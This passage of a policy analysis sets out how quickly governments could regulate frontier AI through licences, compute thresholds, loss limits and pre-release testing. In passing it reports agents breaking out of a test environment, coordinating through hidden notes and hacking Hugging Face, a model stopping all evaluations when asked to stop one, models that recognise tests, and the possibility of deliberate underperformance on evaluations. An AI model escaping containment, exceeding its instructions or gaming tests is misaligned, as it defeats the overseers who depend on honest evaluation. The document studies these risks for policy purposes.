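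The lack of safety standards is a more serious problem. A physician can judge whether a prescription was right, but there is no agreed test for whether a frontier model is safe. Utah also started without much evidence and is collecting it in stages, which supporters of licensing could cite as a precedent. This approach works when mistakes are visible and reversible, and the Utah office says it is less willing to test a use if a wrong answer would do great harm or be hard to undo. Releasing a frontier model only to trusted customers would reveal ordinary faults, but not whether the model could help someone make a weapon, because those customers would not try to use it that way.

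Licences can also become obsolete, as NuScale's first certificate did. The Centre for Future Generations points out that safety tests assume training ends before release, and a model that keeps learning afterwards may come to differ from the one the agency approved. An agency that can revise its conditions can address some of these changes. Utah can also end an agreement at any time, for any reason. A frontier developer would find that hard to accept, because it must commit billions of dollars to data centres before it knows whether it can sell the resulting model.

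Finally, licensing might push development abroad. A country can require a licence for any model sold to its residents, wherever the developer trained it, just as the FDA regulates imported drugs. Few developers would give up the American or European market to avoid a review. But a licence requirement on sales does not work for open-weight models. If foreign open-weight developers match a model three months after its submission, in line with their recent average lag, the same capability will have been public for seven months when a ten-month review ends. They might take longer if they could not study the model because it was still under review. Mark and Scher make the related argument that controls on release would help keep valuable methods from rival countries.

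### How much warning a licence needs

A new American licensing regime would need roughly two and a half to five years of warning. Both figures assume that Congress acts promptly and passes the law in nine months, about as long as California took with SB 53. At the fast end, the agency issues its first licence 20 months later, as the Atomic Energy Commission did, for a total of 29 months. At the slow end, the main rules take 42 months to apply, as they did at the CFPB, and the first review takes another ten months, for a total of 61.

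Adapting a regime takes between a few weeks and about a year and a half. The stock exchanges introduced trading halts five weeks after the flash crash, while Utah took 17 months because it had to create an office first. Export controls can take effect within hours, but only for the activities they cover.

If the warning began with METR's assessment in November 2026 and the danger arrives at the end of 2027, even the fast version of a new licensing regime would issue its first licence about 15 months too late. It could still be ready for dangers that arrive in 2030 or later. Until then, governments would have to rely on conditions that existing regulators can impose.

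## Compute thresholds

A government can set up a compute threshold faster than a licence because no official has to judge whether a model is safe. But training methods keep improving, so a threshold that covers the most dangerous models one year may miss them a year or two later.

### Why legislators chose training compute

For most language models, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. A model with 400 billion parameters that learns from 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about

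6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

The developer decides how much compute to use before training starts, so it knows months ahead whether the model will pass a compute threshold. But nobody can test a model's capabilities until the model exists.

Large training runs also need hardware that few companies can afford. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, a realistic figure for the leading Nvidia chips of 2023, then 30,000 chips need about 96 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $140 million. A law with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations therefore exempts universities and nearly all start-ups. The few companies it covers use data centres that are hard to hide, unless they spread the work over many sites.

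Compute was also a reasonable guide to capability when legislators first adopted it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes a period when a few large laboratories ran a few very long computations whose results defined the frontier.

### The 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ rules

| Rule | Threshold (operations) | Main duties above it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
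| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ | Report training plans, security measures and safety-test results to the government | Revoked January 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Publish a report on each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents; the largest developers also publish a safety framework | In effect since January 2026 |

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". The developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will, so the notice can arrive while the model is still in training. The developer can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if the model is capable enough.

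California reserves its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act uses 10²⁶ as well.

The American executive order shows how quickly a threshold can take effect. President Biden signed it on 30 October 2023 and gave the Commerce Department 90 days to begin requiring reports under an existing statute. A new licensing regime, by comparison, takes at least 29 months to set up. The order was also easy to undo, and President Trump revoked it less than 15 months after Biden signed it.

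### How long a threshold lasts

Call the threshold *T*. A dangerous capability currently takes *k* times that much compute, or *kT*. If algorithmic progress divides the compute needed by *g* every year, then after *t* years the capability takes *kT*/*g*ᵗ. It reaches the threshold when *g*ᵗ = *k*, so

*t* = ln *k* / ln *g*.

| Compute the capability needs now | Years at *g* = 3 | Years at *g* = 6 | Years at *g* = 9 |
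|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times the threshold | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 10 times the threshold | 2.1 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 100 times the threshold | 4.2 | 2.6 | 2.1 |

Warning time depends on the logarithm of the threshold, so lowering the threshold a lot adds only a little time. Cutting it to a tenth adds about 15 months at *g* = 6, and also makes the law cover many more models that pose no danger.

The formula tracks one fixed capability. Developers also use more compute each year on new models, so a threshold can still cover the largest models after older capabilities have fallen below it. Losing coverage of older capabilities matters most for misuse, because an attacker can do harm with a skill that the best models acquired two years earlier. For loss of control, the main question is whether the most capable models still exceed the threshold.

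### Estimates of algorithmic progress

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that *g* is about six. It first puts 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve, which depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty, then finds the values that best fit 1,324 scores. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. On this scale, the best models improved by 0.55 units a year (95 percent confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67).

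Some of that improvement came from extra compute. Epoch AI, the research group where several of the paper's contributors work, separates the effect of compute from that of better methods by comparing each model's capability with the compute its developer used. If ten times as much compute adds *b* units of capability, and better methods add *s* units a year at constant compute, then *g* = 10^(*s*/*b*). Small errors in *b* change *g* a lot because *b* is in the exponent. For example, with an invented value of 0.3 for *s*, *g* is 4.0 if *b* is 0.5, 5.6 if *b* is 0.4 and 10 if *b* is 0.3.

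The sixfold estimate is higher than earlier ones. In 2024, Ho and other colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given performance was halving about every eight months, which implies a *g* of just under three. Their confidence interval for the halving time was five to 14 months, or a *g* between 1.8 and 5.3.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, got a lower figure from an experiment. They combined the best public training recipe of each year from 2019 to 2025 with the public training data of each year, and trained small models on every combination. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44 times, or 1.9 times a year. But their largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, a ten-millionth of California's threshold. They also studied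 only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

The small scale probably makes their estimate too low for frontier models. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help more as training runs get larger. In his made-up example, one technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient at 10²⁵.

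All of these estimates rely on past data, and progress may have sped up since. Using METR's assessment, Cotra calculated that efficiency at Anthropic was improving two to three times as fast as before. Because these gains compound, an old rate of threefold a year would become ninefold at double speed (3²) and 27-fold at triple speed (3³). At 27-fold a year, a capability that requires ten times the threshold amount of compute would fall below the threshold in about eight months. A range of threefold to ninefold a year still seems reasonable for the industry as a whole, but a regulator should not count on a rate in the lower half of that range.

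### Claude models below 10²⁶

In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish gave evidence that California's threshold was already missing important models. He said most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports that Anthropic later clarified that the totals include reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for good results. In a reply there, Vladimir Nesov points out that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may still have exceeded 10²⁶ operations.

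SB 53 does not require Anthropic to publish a report before releasing a model trained with less than 10²⁶ operations, or to report critical safety incidents involving that model. Anthropic must still publish a safety framework if it has trained even one model above that threshold. An equally efficient developer that kept every model just below the threshold would have none of these duties. California took the threshold from the 2023 executive order. Within 11 months of the law taking effect, most new models from one of the leading developers were below the threshold.

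The EU's threshold is ten times lower and probably still covers most of these models, though Anthropic says that many used considerably less than 10²⁶. According to IT之家, Anthropic has also recommended 10²⁵ for large developers in America since June. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he thinks it trains more efficiently than they do. On the sixfold estimate, lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ would restore about 15 months of coverage.

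McCandlish also blames the 10²⁶ threshold for a gap that became obvious in 2026, when OpenAI agents broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. A lower compute threshold might not have changed that, because SB 53 requires a developer to report a loss of control as such only if it causes death or bodily injury.

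The disclosure also weakens the claim that compute is easy to measure. Developers can measure it, but they usually keep the figure secret from competitors, and McCandlish says outsiders have generally overestimated it. Nesov, who studies training compute, had guessed that models in the Opus 4 series took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. The unit is also slightly ambiguous, because chips can perform 8-bit operations at least twice as fast as 16-bit ones and the laws count both the same. A regulator therefore needs access to the records of the developer or of the company that rents it the chips.

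### Distillation, reuse and computation at run time

A developer can also stay below a threshold through distillation, in which a smaller "student" model is trained on text generated by a larger "teacher" model. If the teacher has a trillion parameters and took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train, it needs about 2 × 10²⁴ more to generate a trillion tokens. Training a student with 100 billion parameters on those tokens takes another 6 × 10²³. The AI Act counts the operations used to generate training data, but the total is still only 2.6 × 10²⁴, about a quarter of the EU threshold. The student will be worse than its teacher at many tasks, but it may be as good at the one the regulator is concerned about.

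New York's legislature tried to address this in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025, which covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million. At the chip prices used above, compute for the student model in the example would cost about $3.6 million, so that version would not have covered it.

Ansari lists other techniques from earlier research, such as fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of older models and expanding a trained model into a larger one. SB 53 counts the compute from the original training run together with that from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer cannot avoid the threshold simply by training in stages. The compute is harder to count when a model is assembled from parts of several older ones.

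A model can perform better without extra training by using more compute at run time, either reasoning for longer before it answers or producing many answers and picking the best. Ansari suggests that a capability which takes 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers straight away might take only 10²⁴ in a model that uses these methods. None of the three threshold regimes he compares (the EU's, the revoked American order and Britain's non-statutory rules) attaches duties to run-time compute.

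This substitution takes a lot of compute for a company with millions of customers, but much less for an attacker. A model with 100 billion parameters performs about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations to write a 1,000-token answer, or 2 × 10¹⁶ if it does 100 times as much work. An attacker who wants 1,000 such answers to plan an attack needs 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than a millionth of California's threshold.

Regulators could instead monitor how people use models after release, for example by requiring cloud companies to identify customers who run very large workloads. Ansari rates 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verifying and restricting run-time use, and finds that 15 rely on technology already in commercial production. None of them is adequate against a well-resourced state that runs the model itself. They are also much less effective when people run open-weight models on their own machines.

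### Updating the number

If *g* is six, a regulator that wants the threshold to stay within a factor of three of its original meaning has to revise it about every seven months. The European Commission could just about keep up, because it can change the EU's number by delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if they extend the deadline. California's Department of Technology has to recommend changes to SB 53's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but the legislature must pass them. If a change takes a year to pass and apply, it would take effect when the same capability takes a sixth of the compute it did at the time of the recommendation.

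A law could instead lower the threshold automatically. But a threshold that started at 10²⁶ and fell sixfold a year would reach about 4.6 × 10²³ after three years. A training run of that size costs around $640,000 at the prices above, so universities and small companies would have to comply with rules meant for the largest developers. Any attempt to keep regulating a fixed capability as it gets cheaper runs into this problem, which Toner raises about nonproliferation in general.

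### Spending and capability scores

A threshold on a developer's total spending or revenue avoids some of this, because a large company remains large when methods improve, and leading developers have been spending more every year. Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal to regulate large developers as companies would fit such a threshold, and California's revenue test is already a partial version. The main weakness of a spending or revenue threshold is that it omits a small company that distils a dangerous model cheaply.

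A limit on what a developer spends on a single model would age faster than a limit on operations. If chips perform 1.4 times as many operations per dollar each year, and better methods cut the operations needed for a given capability sixfold, the cost of that capability falls 8.4-fold a year. A capability that costs ten times the spending limit today would fall below it in 13 months, compared with 15 months for one that needs ten times the limit on operations.

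A capability index such as Ho and colleagues' measures what legislators care about more directly than training compute does. It takes account of distillation and reinforcement learning because it measures a model's skills regardless of how the model got them. But the developer learns the score only after training, and possibly after using the model internally for months.

An index would also be awkward to write into a statute. Ho and colleagues had to pick one benchmark, WinoGrande, as the fixed point of their scale, and adding new results to the data can change the estimates for older models. The scores are also not very precise. A table accompanying Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154 on a rescaled version of the index, with a confidence interval from about 152 to 158. If a law set the threshold at 155, the developer and the regulator could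 disagree about whether the model crossed it, and both could defend their positions in court.

A single score also hides differences between skills. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and worse on one that uses images. A model with a modest overall score could be unusually good at designing pathogens. A developer trying to avoid regulation could also train its model to do badly on the tests.

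### Pachocki's proposal and Kaplan's objections

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers should use another measure, pretraining loss, to compare models and agree on safety standards. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before, so a lower loss is better. Perplexity expresses the same thing on a different scale. Pachocki proposes "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that companies would commit not to cross until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Each limit would come with a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

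Loss has two advantages over compute as a basis for limits. It reflects improvements in pretraining methods, so developers could not evade a limit just by becoming more efficient. They can also track loss during training and stop before crossing the limit.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied by publishing his own company's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he welcomes the idea but makes three objections to using loss as a limit, which 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) summarises. The first is that loss misses everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Mowshowitz (2026),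 in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so a loss limit would barely have distinguished them.

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could cheat by changing training in ways that worsen a model's loss but barely reduce its usefulness. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text badly but be almost as useful. A compute threshold is better in this respect, because developers have to use less compute to lower the count.

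The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, simulated tasks in which a model practises, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports Anthropic's further concern that companies could use the wait to find better ways to train.

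The first objection rules out a limit based on loss alone, but Pachocki did not propose that. According to Larsen and colleagues, he had himself named four problems: progress outside pretraining, the difficulty of comparing laboratories, the weak connection between loss and any particular danger, and uncertainty about how low loss can go. Kaplan would add measures of overall capability after training, of the ability to evade monitoring and of how much AI speeds up AI research. Larsen and colleagues also think loss limits would be useful alongside other measures, but worse than some other ways of slowing development.

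The comparison problem is easier to fix. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) explains that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. If two models predict a passage equally well overall, but one splits it into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,600, the second model's loss per token is about 19 percent lower. A regulator could instead measure loss per character on a shared text that no developer had seen. An independent party would have to keep that text secret and run the test.

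A limit on loss might also leave little time to act. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when log-perplexity on OpenAI's measure falls to between 0.68 and 0.70. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that log-perplexity has fallen by 0.156 a year since February 2026, about seven times faster than from 2022 to 2025. At that rate, OpenAI would cross the range in under seven weeks, compared with 11 months at the earlier rate. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the change is partly an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that it tested the models on a small amount of text.

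| Measure | When the figure is available | Effect of better training methods | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | The same capability takes less compute, so the threshold ages | Distillation and run-time computation |
| Developer's spending | From company accounts | Small, as long as leading developers keep spending more | Small, efficient developers |
| Capability index | After training | The score rises with them | Unusual skills and deliberate underperformance |
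| Pretraining loss | During training | The loss falls with improvements in pretraining | Reinforcement learning |

Compute is the only one of these that a developer can calculate for a particular model before training it. Ansari would therefore keep compute thresholds as a first filter to decide which models deserve a closer look, and use other instruments for the rest.

### Setting the number late

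A compute threshold can be introduced quickly because developers already record how much compute they use in training. The government does not need to invent a test or hire people who can tell whether a model is dangerous, and checking a model against the threshold takes little more than a multiplication. But the relationship between training compute and danger is not fixed, so a threshold that was a good proxy under one year's training methods becomes a worse one as those methods change.

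A threshold starts to age when legislators choose the number, which can be long before the law binds anyone. If a dangerous capability requires ten times the threshold compute on that day, and *g* is six, the threshold stops covering it after about 15 months. An order under existing powers that binds after three months, like the one of 2023, would cover the capability for 12 months. A statute that takes 12 months to bind, as SB 53 did, would cover it for three months. One that takes 22 months, as New York's does, would begin to apply about seven months after the threshold had stopped covering the capability.

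Legislators can avoid most of this loss by putting the duties in the statute and letting the regulator set the number shortly before the duties apply. A threshold that takes 12 months to set up then has the full 15 months of useful life. If the warning began with METR's assessment in November 2026 and the danger arrives at the end of 2027, just under 14 months later, such a law would take effect less than two months before the danger arrives. An order under existing powers, with its number fixed at the start, would apply from February 2027. It would still cover the capability at the end of the year if *g* is six, but not if *g* is nine.

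## Testing models before release

A compute threshold identifies which models to examine, but someone must then test what they can do. In 2026 the United States organised a national system for this testing in under four months. It could move that quickly because it already had a testing institute and made participation voluntary for companies.

### How an evaluation works

Evaluators first need a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed. The version on sale refuses many dangerous requests, which hides what someone could do after getting around the safeguards. Developers often give these less restricted versions to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI's agreements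 with developers also allow tests on classified systems.

Next, the evaluator tries to draw out the model's full ability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes how staff did this when testing for biological weapons risk. They gave the model search tools and software for long tasks, let it reason at length, and rewrote their instructions after studying where it failed. They ran the automated tests on several versions saved during training and reported the highest score. Evaluators who skip this work can make a model look safer than it is, because users will keep finding better methods after release.

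The evaluator then compares the results with a level of danger. Anthropic uses two levels for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known weapon. It reaches the higher one if it can significantly help, for example, a team backed by experts create a new weapon that could do far more damage than COVID-19. One check for the higher level was an "uplift trial", in which biology PhDs used Mythos to plan a catastrophic scenario. Every plan had critical flaws, whereas experts could consistently produce largely workable ones. Anthropic concluded that Mythos was below the higher level, but it was less sure about the lower level and applied strong safeguards anyway.

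Finally, the evaluator writes a report, and somebody decides whether to release the model, restrict it or withhold it. At Anthropic, specialists write up their findings, colleagues comment, and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final judgement about risk. With Mythos, the company was most worried about hacking. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model found flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. Anthropic kept the model from the public and offered it to about 50 organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June these organisations had found more than 10,000 severe flaws, and that Anthropic was adding about 150 more organisations.

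Anthropic's safety policy did not require it to withhold Mythos. A company under more commercial pressure could have followed the same policy, obtained the same results and released the model.

### From Mythos to the White House accord

| Date in 2026 | Step | Days since 7 April | What companies agreed to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces that it is withholding Mythos | 0 | Nothing; Anthropic acted alone |
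| 5 May | CAISI signs agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | 28 | Let CAISI test models before and after release |
| 2 June | President Trump signs an executive order on AI security | 56 | Nothing yet; agencies had to design a framework |
| 1 August | Agencies finish the voluntary framework | 116 | Accept a process for government review of up to 30 days |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence | 175 | Set up internal controls, outside audits and board oversight |
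| 31 December | Deadline for the six to hire outside auditors | 268 | Hire an auditor |

CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, when it signed the May agreements. NIST says the agreements support "voluntary product improvements", so a developer that disagrees with CAISI's findings can still release its model.

Trump had planned to sign the executive order on 21 May, but PBS reports that he cancelled the event because he disliked the text. He signed it 12 days later, and the main change was a shorter review. The May draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. The signed order allows up to 30 days.

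The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave agencies 60 days to produce a classified test of hacking ability and a voluntary framework for reviews. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". The 30-day period comes before the developer shares the model with other trusted partners, which may be well before the public launch. The order says this part does not authorise a mandatory licence. Because the test measures only hacking, it could miss a model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at designing pathogens.

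Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reports that the agencies met their deadline, but the White House would not say what was in the framework. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Most of what outsiders know comes from unnamed sources. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that the framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose national security risks, though one source said officials had not clearly defined either term. It appears to exclude open-weight models, including the Chinese ones that most worry officials in Washington.

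The government has a good reason to keep the test secret, since developers could train a model to do well or badly on questions they had seen. That reason doesn't apply to the procedure. The order classifies the test but not the framework, and a company cannot know what it would be volunteering for unless officials have briefed it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert able to catch mistakes.

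The accord covers more dangers than the order does. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: companies should monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and have independent board members oversee it all. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duty. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as industry self-regulation with a vague reference to future laws.

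More than two months later, a White House task force that met the six companies set the auditor deadline, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, adds that the companies set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. These dates make the accord easier to check, but a company that misses one faces only embarrassment.

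### The Fable recall

The government forced a company to act once during these months. To comply with the export controls of 12 June, Anthropic had to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours in total helping to attack Fable's safeguards before launch. None of them had found a universal jailbreak, meaning a trick that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities.

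The government seems to have acted on a report of a much narrower jailbreak. Anthropic says the demonstration it reviewed found only a few minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic has an interest in playing the problem down, and the government's letter gave no details, so it is hard to tell who was right. The government lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. The two sides had tested the model together without agreeing on how serious a jailbreak would have to be to justify a recall.

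### Why it took months instead of years

The United States already had a testing body before Mythos. President Biden's 2023 executive order led to the AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration later renamed CAISI. The institute had had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI since 2024. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* notes that it kept testing models even after the new administration was expected to shift its focus to speeding up AI. If the administration had closed the institute in 2025, officials would have had to rebuild it after Mythos.

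They also needed nothing from Congress, because the companies were willing to cooperate. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* reports that the laboratories saw cooperation partly as a way to avoid more drastic measures. Much of the framework may just be existing practice written down. Semafor said it was expected to mirror evaluations already under way, and Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, mentions that the government worked closely with OpenAI before GPT-5.6 came out on 9 July.

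The 116 days show how soon a government can organise testing when the companies agree to it. They are not strictly a set-up time, because the framework is still not binding. The trading halts of 2010 came sooner and were compulsory.

Even 116 days was too slow for the capability that had prompted the effort. According to Axios, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos by early May, about four weeks after Anthropic's announcement. Customers were using GPT-5.5 before the framework existed, though its safeguards meant that not every criminal gained the abilities of Mythos. If the warning began on 7 April, the government had about a month to act on it, and could do so only through its existing agreements.

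### How quickly tests wear out

A test stops being useful for comparing models once they all get nearly everything right. ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test in which a model must work out how to solve unfamiliar environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the best models scored under 1 percent. In November the foundation verified that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100 percent with a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models. The same model scored 70.3 percent with the standard set-up.

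The gap between those two November scores comes entirely from how the testers ran the model. An official who saw only the standard result would have thought the model failed almost a third of the test. So evaluators work hard to draw out a model's full ability, and a low score from a hurried test is weak evidence of safety.

Even the standard version is quickly losing its usefulness as scores rise. If scores follow an S-shaped curve, as Ho and colleagues assume for benchmarks in general, and the March score is treated as 1 percent, the rise to 70.3 percent in eight months implies that the best score takes just under nine months to go from 5 to 95 percent. If officials had begun work on a similar test when METR published its assessment on 5 November 2026, and finished it in 60 days as the June order required, it would stop being useful around the end of September 2027, three months before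 the danger arrives if it comes at the end of that year.

Models are also reaching the top of the scale on safety tests, which, unlike ARC-AGI-3, are meant to measure danger. Anthropic reports that Mythos did so on many of the company's most concrete, objectively scored evaluations. The company therefore had to rely more on trends across models, which it calls noisy and backward-looking, and on staff impressions, which it calls subjective. Tests of specialised laboratory skills may stay useful for longer.

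If a model gets full marks on a test of hacking skills, the evaluator still learns that it has at least those skills. But the evaluator can no longer use the test to show that the model is below a higher level of danger, which a developer usually needs to show before a release. Institutes therefore have to keep writing harder tests, and each one takes people who could otherwise be testing models.

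### Models at work before their release

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos on 24 February, six weeks before the public heard of it. For the first time, the company delayed wide internal use of a model for a safety review, which lasted 24 hours. jc-aiwiki's *Claude Mythos Preview*, a summary of the system card, reports that a team ran about 12 checks in parallel during the review, including attempts to get the model to steal its own weights and a replay of a week of real coding requests.

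Anthropic's Mythos Preview passed testing, but IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most concerning behaviour appeared only later, while staff were using the model under monitoring. In one incident, someone asked the model to stop one evaluation and it shut down all of them, despite warnings to be careful. Nearly all the severe incidents involved early versions, and Anthropic describes the final model as greatly improved. A government review just before release would have covered only the final version.

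According to Nolan, OpenAI researchers traced the break-in at Hugging Face back to early May, when agents evaluating an unreleased model got stuck on security tasks and began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. The agents then shared partial exploits and divided up the work. The break-in became public in July. Under the framework, developers are asked to submit models as close to launch as possible, so a review would probably have come too late to catch this. Staff access to a model is reportedly limited while the government reviews it, but by then staff may have been using the model for months.

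### Thirty days of testing

Results from testing a nearly finished model apply to what customers will get, but testing that late leaves little time. Anthropic's expert attacks and uplift trials took so long that it ran them on an earlier version of Mythos, then used automated tests to check that the earlier version's abilities were comparable to the later one's. Government testers who see only the nearly finished model have 30 days for all their testing.

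A short testing window matters most for rare behaviour. As an invented example, suppose a model does something dangerous in one of every 10,000 day-long sessions, and an institute can run 500 such sessions at once.

| Length of test | Sessions | Chance of seeing the behaviour at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day (Anthropic's internal review) | 500 | 5% |
| 14 days (some industry officials' preference) | 7,000 | 50% |
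| 30 days (the signed order) | 15,000 | 78% |
| 90 days (the May draft) | 45,000 | 99% |

If customers then ran a million such sessions a day, the behaviour would occur about 100 times a day. With three times the computing power, the institute could test as thoroughly in 30 days as in 90, so more money can partly make up for a shorter testing period. It can't shorten trials with human volunteers, who need weeks to learn and attempt a task.

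### Models that recognise a test

More test sessions don't help if the model behaves differently because it suspects a test. According to jc-aiwiki, Anthropic examined Mythos's internal activity and found that the model privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29 percent of transcripts from the company's main behavioural tests, though this does not prove that it changed its behaviour.

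How much the 29 percent matters depends on which tests the model recognises. If its suspicions were spread evenly across tests, and it always behaved well when suspicious, testers would observe 71 percent of the true rate of bad behaviour and could correct for the error. But if it recognised every test of, say, whether it would steal its own weights, testers would see no attempts, however often it would try in real use. Contrived, high-stakes tests are probably the easiest for a model to recognise, and they also matter most for loss of control.

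Anthropic tried two partial remedies for test awareness in Mythos. Researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with suspecting a test, and they used real requests from staff instead of invented ones. Both remedies require access that a company does not normally give outsiders.

### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator could help with all of these problems. This is an outside assessor who works inside the company with access like an employee's. The evaluator sees models when staff start using them, can follow them for months, and can study ordinary work, which a model is less likely to mistake for a test. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission similarly keeps resident inspectors at operating reactors.

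METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic are the closest example so far. Anthropic's heavy redactions showed how much such work depends on the host company, and an assessor who wants to be invited back may hesitate to publish harsh conclusions.

The auditors that the six companies are hiring could become embedded evaluators if the companies give them enough access. If they start on 1 January 2027 and work at METR's pace, their first findings will arrive in the second half of March, more than 11 months after Anthropic announced Mythos. A single team visiting the six companies in turn would need 66 weeks, so each company needs its own team, but few people have the necessary skills.

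The companies will also be paying their own auditors. The Federation of American Scientists suggests having federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the government's testing standards. These centres don't depend on developers' money, and they already have secure buildings and technical staff, so the extra step should not add much delay. For the same reasons, they would be well suited to working inside AI companies, though they would still need a company's permission or a law requiring the company to let them in.

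### With and without an existing institute

A government that already has a testing institute and willing companies needs about one to five months of warning. The lower figure covers one 30-day review using existing tests. The higher figure adds the 116 days the United States took to finish its framework, for a total of 146 days.

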